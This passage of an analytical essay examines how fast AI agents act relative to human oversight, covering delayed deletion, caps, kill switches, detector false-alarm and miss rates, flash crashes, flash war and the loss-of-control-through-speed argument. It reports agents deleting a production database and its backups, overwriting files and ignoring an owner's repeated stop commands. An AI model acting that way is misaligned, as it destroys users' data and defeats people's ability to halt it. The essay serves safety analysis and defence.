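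Neither kind of cap would have saved the PocketOS database, because the agent deleted it and its backups with a single call, as Live Science reports. Even a limit of one deletion a day would have allowed that call. When one action can cause serious damage, a company has to limit what the action can affect or make it reversible.

### Permissions, delays and backups

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can access and change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, and finds that 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Confining agents to the project folder would have prevented much of this harm, but agents often need access to files elsewhere. Programs read their settings from other folders, and installing a software package may change files that several projects share. A company could give agents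 read-only access to those folders, but an agent could still leak any passwords and access keys it read there.

Permissions also tend to spread when one agent hands work to another. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on only the permissions the next task needs. They also recommend rechecking permissions at every sensitive action, because someone may have withdrawn them since the task began.

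Delayed deletion makes data unavailable at once but erases it later, which lengthens the time to harm from seconds to days. Jer Crane raised the alarm about the PocketOS database within ten minutes, so the 48-hour delay that Railway now applies would have given him time to cancel the deletion himself.

Even a 48-hour delay before deletion becomes permanent can be too short. Data that an agent deletes at six on a Friday evening is gone at six on Sunday evening, 14 hours before anyone arrives at eight on Monday. A week's delay would cover weekends and most public holidays. The main drawbacks are extra storage and slower removal of data that somebody does want deleted, such as a former customer's personal details.

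Delaying deletion doesn't protect against overwriting, which can destroy a file just as thoroughly. Writing was the most common harmful operation in the 207 reports, at 44%. Agents replaced real content with placeholders or invented data, or left files empty. The computer handles each of these changes as an ordinary save, so the storage system has to keep earlier versions of every file.

Backups must also be stored where the agent cannot change them. Neither PocketOS nor the developer who lost 48,218 files had a recent copy of their own in a separate place. An hourly backup under a separate account would have limited either loss to about an hour's work plus the time to restore the data.

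### Limits on numbers, and automatic stops

Some agents can start other agents, so their number can grow without anyone deciding to add more. If every agent starts one more every ten minutes, a single agent becomes 64 in an hour and 4,096 in two. At the median rate on the Harvard cluster, 4,096 agents would take about 868,000 actions an hour, while a limit of ten agents would hold the total to 2,120.

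Reid and colleagues recommend limits on the number of agents, their requests and the computing resources they use. They also say that shutting down an agent should shut down all the agents it has started, because those agents may otherwise carry on unnoticed. As a fallback, each agent can have a fixed lifespan. An agent that shuts down after an hour can take only about 212 more actions, even if everyone has forgotten about it.

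Automatic stops shorten response time by removing the human decision. *AIR* gives the example of a coding agent that copies sensitive system files into a temporary folder when asked to gather configuration information. A rule detects the copies, deletes them and checks that the folder contains no others. The system then writes a new rule that blocks similar copying but still lets the agent copy ordinary project files.

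### The cost of false alarms

An automatic stop will sometimes halt an agent that is doing nothing wrong. A detector that wrongly fires on 0.1% of actions would halt an agent taking 212 actions an hour about once every 4.7 hours. With 700 agents, roughly the number that joined the Hugging Face attack, it would cause about 148 false stops an hour. If a person needed two minutes to check and restart each agent, the company would need five people doing nothing else.

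Real detectors can be worse than that. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If that rate applied to every action and each block halted the agent, one agent would stop about every 71 minutes, and 700 agents would stop a combined 594 times an hour.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the detector catches 83% of those, like the March version of auto mode. If it also blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, then in 100,000 actions it would catch about eight dangerous ones and block about 400 harmless ones. Someone who has investigated 40 false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next alarm.

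Making a detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Auto mode's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to about a twentieth of their previous number but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

Anthropic makes false alarms less disruptive by blocking the action without halting the agent, so the agent can look for a safer approach and nobody has to restart it. At the Harvard rate, one retry takes about 17 seconds. The 148 false alarms an hour among 700 agents would then waste about 42 minutes of the agents' combined 700 hours.

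Claude Code falls back to approval prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If false alarms were independent, an agent would get three in a row about once in eight years of continuous work, but they probably cluster, because an agent may keep trying versions of the same harmless command. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 blocks in about 24 hours without doing anything wrong. If no user is available to ask, Claude Code ends the process, so false alarms alone could stop an agent left running over a weekend.

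Users also need a way to find out why software has blocked an action. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* describes three episodes in which software blocked an action the user had clearly authorised and left no way forward. In one, OpenAI's Codex would not delete cache folders (temporary files) even though the user had given it full access. The only explanation was "blocked by policy". The cause was a saved setting that differed from the one on the screen. People who often run into this may turn the protection off.

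### When stopping or undoing fails

Gardhouse and colleagues are right that a kill switch needs a trigger somebody has foreseen, but this matters less when the trigger measures damage instead of its cause. An operator can set an agent to stop after 1,000 deletions without predicting why it might delete 5,000 files. But someone still has to think of counting deletions, and that trigger would not stop an agent that was sending customers the wrong prices.

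A stop command can also fail. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, describes how an agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and ignored her repeated attempts to stop it remotely. She had to intervene physically. A message asking an agent to stop is just another input to the model, so the agent may carry on. Cutting off the agent's access at the service it is using, in this case the email account, is usually safer because it works wherever the agent is running.

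Shutting down an agent is harder when it works across several companies' systems, because no single company can revoke every credential and some services may take hours to answer. A company can prepare by keeping a list of the credentials each agent holds and by practising the shutdown. Ghanem recommends timing these drills. If a drill takes 20 minutes, the company should assume a real response will take at least that long when it sets its other limits.

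Rollback cannot undo a data leak. Leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys accounted for 17% of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The owner can replace a stolen key before anyone uses it, but a stranger who has read a customer's medical history will still know it. Rollback can also erase legitimate changes, since restoring a database to its state at noon removes every legitimate booking made after noon. For these harms, a company has to rely mainly on narrow permissions and on approval before the agent acts.

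Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new system and deletes each old record after copying it. If it stops midway, neither system has a complete set. Restarting may be dangerous too, especially if the agent repeats a payment. Zheng and colleagues warn that an agent that has lost its record of what it did may repeat steps such as submitting a job or sending a notification.

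Agents can also respond badly when a step fails. In one case in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, a command to move some folders failed, and the agent then deleted the originals. The user had no backup and lost five project directories.

Engineers have long had ways to reduce these risks. A database can group changes so either all of them take effect or none do, and a payment system can give each payment a unique number and reject duplicates. A stop can block an agent from changing anything but still let it read, so it can report what it left unfinished. In the migration example, the agent could copy all the records first, check the copies, and delete the old records only after a delay. Stopping it at any point would then leave at least one complete set.

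Gardhouse and colleagues think the EU AI Act's requirement of a safe halt assumes a degree of control that is hard to achieve with agents. That seems right for an agent with access to many systems, but less so for one that makes grouped changes to a single database. Whether a safe halt is possible depends largely on how the company has designed the task.

### How much speed the limits cost

Gardhouse and colleagues also object that oversight is expensive and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work by itself. Limits do reduce that benefit. A capped script takes longer, an agent with narrow permissions gets stuck more often, and somebody has to maintain the rules.

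The loss can be small if the limits apply mainly to dangerous actions. Auto mode lets an agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without a check by the detector, because reading changes nothing and programmers can usually reverse an edit. The cap of 100 deletions a minute would not slow an agent writing a report. A company can also raise a limit for one task, for example by allowing 8,000 deletions when it expects about 7,300.

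Some government agencies think such limits are worthwhile even when they substantially reduce efficiency. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on adopting agents. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency (quoted in Autokaam's *five eyes spook shops warn agentic ai too wonky*). That is sensible for a hospital's records, but a programmer working on a disposable copy of a project could reasonably choose speed.

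### Letting AI respond to AI

If an attack moves faster than people can respond, defenders may want an AI system that can act without asking them first. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, reports that Google Cloud's chief operating officer told a security conference in March that the response "has to be AI fighting AI" because breakout times had fallen from more than ten minutes to under 30 seconds. That figure is close to the fastest breakout CrowdStrike has recorded, while its average is 29 minutes. Many companies cannot respond within 29 minutes, so there is still a good case for automating the first response.

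PayPal's head of security told the same conference that his company removes people from the decision in some cases where it has "100% certainty" that an activity is harmful. A company can act on much less certainty when the response disrupts little work and can be reversed. Suppose that cutting off an employee's laptop loses one hour of work, and that a successful intrusion would lose 1,000. If the cut-off reliably prevents the intrusion, it is worth making whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.1%. Cutting off a central server might lose 500 hours, which would raise the threshold to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company might automate the laptop cut-off and leave the server decision to a person.

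AI systems can already do some defensive work on their own. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, they found 54 of 63 flaws planted in software and produced accepted patches for most of them, with no human involvement allowed. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws. Ghanem gives the average cost as about $152 a task. These results are strong evidence that AI can find and repair flaws, but weaker evidence that it can defend a live network, where a wrong decision can take down a service that people are using.

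There is more direct evidence that AI can stop an agent's mistakes. Anthropic says that auto mode kept one of the company's own agents from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster). The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, when a person might have had only seconds to react. That account comes from the company that sells the product. Unlike the human testers, auto mode caught as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on.

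The main technical argument against relying on AI to check AI is that two models may make the same mistakes. Suppose one in 100 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and a checker generally misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are unrelated, one in 1,000 of the agent's actions will be dangerous and missed by the checker. If the checker resembles the agent and misses half of that agent's dangerous actions, the figure rises to one in 200. Ghanem calls the ratio of these two rates, five in this example, the coincident-failure ratio, and recommends measuring it for each pair of systems and again whenever either model changes.

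An AI checker bought from another company may still share the agent's blind spots, because many models learn from the same public text and code. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study, combining five versions gave less than half the improvement that fully independent errors would have allowed. Using different models helps, but a simple counter that stops deletions at 1,000 shares none of a language model's blind spots. It makes sense to use such counters wherever the harm is easy to count, and to save AI checkers for actions whose danger depends on context.

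An automated defender can also do harm by responding to the wrong thing. If it cuts off a healthy payment server, it causes an outage itself, and an attacker might provoke it into doing so. Two companies' defenders might react to each other, as trading programs did in the flash crash. Blocks that expire automatically limit the damage, and so does a cap on how many machines the defender may cut off in an hour. Other agents need the same limits, and the company has to set them before an attack begins.

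Ghanem would also keep a way to halt the defender from outside, because an attacker who has compromised the model may have compromised every check that runs on it. A simple independent program could trigger the halt within seconds, but a named person would set its threshold and be responsible for the result.

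## The argument that speed could cost people control

In the accidents and attacks described so far, people eventually regained control. Some researchers fear that AI could speed up events across a whole society so much that people would never catch up. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, breaks the argument for this fear into four premises in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

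1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster changes leave people with less control, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response.
3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

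AI Impacts compares the problem to stopping a car. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes one and a half seconds to react travels about 42 metres before touching the brake, and better brakes don't shorten that distance.

The first and third premises are about what may happen, so the argument supports only the conclusion that a risk exists. AI Impacts does not estimate how large the risk is.

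### Fast actions and fast arrivals

The argument has several versions, which depend on different kinds of speed. In one, AI systems act much faster than the people they replace. The Harvard cluster provides a rough measure of this. Agents there issued commands about 20 times as fast as people but finished whole experiment cycles only about twice as fast.

In another version of the argument, new AI systems arrive faster than society can adapt to them. This depends very little on how fast an agent acts. Models could work no faster than people and still be replaced every two months by more capable ones, before anyone had learned how the old ones fail. AI Impacts adds that AI could speed up the invention of other technologies, such as weapons, and that technology could change society faster than before.

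The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, argued in 2021 that if highly capable AI agents follow soon after the first serious warnings, researchers and governments have little time to act on what they learned from those warnings. For example, a six-month safety test is of little use if the developer replaces the model after three months.

The second premise is true only within limits. Extra speed takes away control only when it makes a response too late that would otherwise have come in time. If a problem takes ten years to become serious and a government needs one year to respond, doubling the problem's speed still leaves four years to spare. If the government would never have responded, the extra speed makes no difference either.

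### Share prices that move in under 1.5 seconds

Stock markets provide evidence that machines can already act too fast for people to intervene. In 2013, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues published *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, a study of "mini flash crashes", in which a share's price moves at least 0.8% in one direction within 1.5 seconds. They found that 18,520 of these events occurred between 2006 and 2011, according to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*.

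Johnson blamed the way trading programs interact. In a University of Miami announcement, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), he said that when many programs adopt the same behaviour, they form a "cyber mob" that attacks one part of the market. He thought the same pattern might appear in cyberwarfare. Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us* warned that such an event could also bring down energy infrastructure, but this was speculation, and the study had examined only share prices.

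Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) later disputed the cause in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, which examined 5,529 of these events from 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60% of them, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5%, and in more than 40%, a single order was enough to meet the 0.8% threshold. A person can place a large order. Many of these events could therefore have happened without feedback between programs. But the trading records were accurate only to the second, which is a serious weakness in a study of events this short.

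*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) used much more precise records and reached a similar conclusion. It found 526 events among 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, about a third of them on one day in January 2021 when share prices were unusually volatile. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices tended to widen before an event, which suggests there were too few offers in the market to absorb an order. Guhr also worked on the earlier study, so the two are not fully independent.

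This dispute doesn't much affect the third premise, because the price has finished moving before anyone can step in, whether a program or a person placed the order. But none of these events was a catastrophe. The average move in Braun and colleagues' data was about 1.5%, and each event directly affected only one stock. The flash crash of May 2010 did far more damage, though it was slow enough for people to watch.

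The market kept working through thousands of events that were too fast for anyone to control in real time. Events this fast endanger a society only if each one can do much more damage than these did, or if one sets off another.

### Paul Scharre's flash war

Automated weapons could meet both conditions. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described how in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He imagines thousands of drones on each side of a front, finding targets and responding to the enemy without waiting for orders. Commanders could change the general instructions but not intervene in individual exchanges. In a "flash war", the two sides' machines would escalate the fighting before anyone could stop them.

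Suppose each side's system responds to an attack with twice as many drones as the other side just used. If each response takes ten seconds, an attack by one drone leads to an attack by 1,024 after 100 seconds. If people approve each response, taking ten minutes each time, the same escalation takes an hour and 40 minutes, which is long enough for one government to call the other. In this invented example, both systems could follow their instructions perfectly and still produce a battle that neither side wanted.

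Militaries have used machines that act this fast for decades, though only for narrow purposes. Scharre says that air and missile defences have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, because incoming missiles can leave people too little time to react. Forces have rarely used these modes in combat. In two accidents in 2003, Patriot missile defence systems fired on friendly aircraft.

He expects competition to extend this kind of automation. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked what the United States would do if its rivals' machines made bad decisions "but they're faster". A military might prefer to keep people involved in each decision but stop doing so for fear of losing. Stock exchanges can pause trading, but battlefields have no such mechanism, as Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018).

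The scenario goes well beyond the current evidence. Scharre thinks war on this scale is probably several decades away, and in the interview he described most of the drones in Ukraine as remotely controlled. Drones also have to fly to their targets, and armies run out of them, so a physical battle would escalate more slowly than a price can fall. Cyberattacks have fewer of these delays.

A country could also limit its own weapons, for example by requiring a person's approval after the first 20 launches. But an enemy that learned of the limit could send 21 drones. A limit is much easier to accept if the other side has one too, so governments have a reason to negotiate.

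### What the US and China said in November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

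China's account was more general. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) adds that China's account included a pledge of more cooperation on AI. Xi had already used the phrase "under human control" in Washington that September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows.

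Voice of America reported in November that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The missing details matter because Bessent described the agreement in two ways. His first version covered "any" military decision by AI. Later in the same interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An automatic missile defence that fires without human approval would probably break the first rule but not the second.

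The second version would do little to prevent a flash war. A person could approve the launch of a drone swarm in the morning and have no part in what it did that afternoon. Escalation could also happen through many small responses, none of which counts as a major operation. To prevent this, the two governments would have to agree on which decisions a person must make and how much time that person must have. They would also need to check each other's weapons, which is difficult because the same drone can run with or without human control, depending on its software.

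China and the US have put more in writing about communication. After a summit in September, both said they would set up a channel for incidents involving AI and sign a memorandum on preventing military crises (Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two militaries would sign the memorandum "as soon as possible". The channel could help stop a conflict that escalates over hours, but not the invented exchange above, which reached 1,024 drones in less than two minutes.

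Broader rules look unlikely for now. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Catastrophes that take minutes, hours or weeks

Nuclear war is the clearest example of an irreversible catastrophe that could be under way within minutes. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and Scharre says leaders who receive a warning have only minutes to decide whether to launch their own weapons before losing them.

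In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles. He checked with radar operators, who saw nothing, and reported a malfunction, though according to Scharre he put the odds that the attack was real at about even. Those few minutes of human judgement mattered a great deal, and a faster system that launched on the warning alone would have left no time for it.

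AI could also give such an officer more time. If leaders have ten minutes and staff spend six of them checking the warning, software that checks it in one minute leaves nine for the decision instead of four. Scharre sees a legitimate case for using AI this way, though a false warning that looks more convincing could make the decision worse.

A power grid can also fail very fast. On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about a minute, though not because of an attack. Operators had restored almost all of the supply by the next morning. An outage of several hours is costly and can kill people, but a catastrophe would probably require one lasting days or weeks, until hospitals ran out of generator fuel and water stopped flowing. An attack that physically damaged large transformers could cause that, because replacements often take a year or more to arrive. People might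 be too slow to respond in the first minute of such an attack, but the repairs would depend almost entirely on them.

A biological attack would take much longer. An attacker would have to obtain materials and do laboratory work, and the disease would need time to spread from person to person. If infections doubled every four days, an outbreak would take about 53 days to grow from 100 cases to a million. Starting the response two weeks earlier would mean facing about one eleventh as many cases. AI might shorten some of the preparation, but it would not shorten the incubation period.

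The two fastest examples depend on systems people built beforehand. A single decision can start a nuclear war only because governments keep missiles ready to launch, and a fault can black out a country only because its grid is connected. In both cases the danger comes from how much one action can affect, so keeping AI agents away from the controls would reduce the risk more than slowing them down. The biological case allows time for detection and treatment, but that time helps only if somebody uses it. OpenAI's delays before and during July 2026 show that an organisation can have weeks of warning and still respond too late.

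### The bottleneck objection

Laboratory work and repairs are bottlenecks, slow steps that limit how fast a whole process can go. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think such steps will set the pace of AI's effects. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they expect it to transform society, but no faster than people and organisations can change.

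They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If discovering a drug takes three years and testing it takes seven, making discovery ten times as fast only cuts the total from ten years to 7.3. Other people can be bottlenecks too, since a plan that needs a supplier, a bank and a hundred employees can fail because one of them asks questions.

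Narayanan and Kapoor made a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a laboratory breakthrough may take a long time to change how a hospital works. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

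This is a strong objection to the idea that society as a whole will change overnight, but where adoption faces few obstacles, the use of agents can grow faster than the rules for it. On GitHub, agents' share of pull requests more than doubled between March and September 2026, while the EU postponed its main requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems. Programmers are unusually easy to reach with new software, so other professions may adopt agents more slowly.

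AI can also do harm without going through some of the steps that delay its benefits. A hospital has to test an AI system, train its staff and satisfy regulators before patients benefit, but someone using AI to attack the hospital doesn't have to do any of this. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI's agents would enter its network.

Bottlenecks also slow the response. The committees and approvals that keep a company from adopting a risky system too quickly may also keep it from shutting one down. Kapoor and colleagues call for serious reforms of existing institutions and much more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They see understanding a bottleneck as only the start. If AI makes drug testing faster, for example, testing will limit the pace of change less than it does now.

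People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, reply that it would remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues answer that this view often ignores organisations, regulation and society altogether. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended AI research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced in their first tests. But they accept that progress has been rapid on tasks with easily checked answers, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models, so the results could change quickly. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for cells to grow and factories to be built, but it might need much less time to persuade an official or win a contract.

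### If defenders speed up too

The most direct objection to the second and third premises is that AI can help people respond faster. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a shorter version of AI Impacts' list, points out that the pace at which people can take part is not fixed. Hugging Face, for example, used agents to read the log of the July attack.

How much AI helps defenders depends on which parts of their response it speeds up. Suppose an attack does one unit of damage a minute and defenders need 60 minutes to respond, with 30 to detect the attack, 20 to decide what to do and 10 to stop it. AI then makes the attack, the detection and the stopping ten times as fast, but people still need 20 minutes to decide. The response now takes 24 minutes, and the damage rises from 60 units to 240.

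If software also makes the decision, and does so ten times as fast, the response takes six minutes and the damage returns to 60. Defenders have kept up, but only by removing people from the decision. So if attackers and defenders speed up equally, the damage can stay constant and the third premise can still become true.

Defenders can do much of their work before an attack, an advantage this example leaves out. A company that uses AI to repair a flaw in March does not need a fast response to someone who tries to exploit it in June. Early repairs help most against known kinds of attack, and less if new AI systems arrive so fast that each one finds flaws the last round of repairs missed. That possibility is the version of the argument about society failing to adapt.

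### Whether people need to be involved all the time

If machines do come to make most fast decisions, the argument depends on its fourth premise. That premise seems too strong if it means that people must take part in every decision. No one approves each inflation of a car's airbag, and waiting for approval would make the car less safe. But people chose in advance when the airbag should inflate, and engineers can change the design after a bad accident. Exchanges control fast trading in much the same way, by setting limits beforehand and revising them when something goes wrong.

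The premise is much more plausible as a claim about those rules. If AI systems set the limits, judged whether they had worked and replaced them before anyone understood the results, people would have no obvious way to correct a mistake. People could end up in this position by handing over one decision after another to keep up with competitors, even if no single agent acted especially fast.

AI Impacts also raises the objection that deliberate human choices may never have mattered much to the survival of civilisation. Petrov's decision is evidence against that, though one case is not enough to settle it. People have also corrected many smaller failures, and a society that can no longer do this could decline without a dramatic disaster.

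AI Impacts also suggests that the argument may be too broad, since it seems to justify worry about many other technologies. Computer trading, for example, is faster than any AI agent and has not destroyed the economy. One reply is that trading programs do a narrow job under rules that people write, while AI could take over writing the rules too. That is a reason to think AI might be different, but it doesn't show how likely the worst outcome is. The destruction of humanity would be unprecedented, and AI Impacts accepts that expecting it should require strong evidence. Market records and a few near misses are not nearly strong enough, though they are good reasons to expect smaller accidents that nobody can stop in time.
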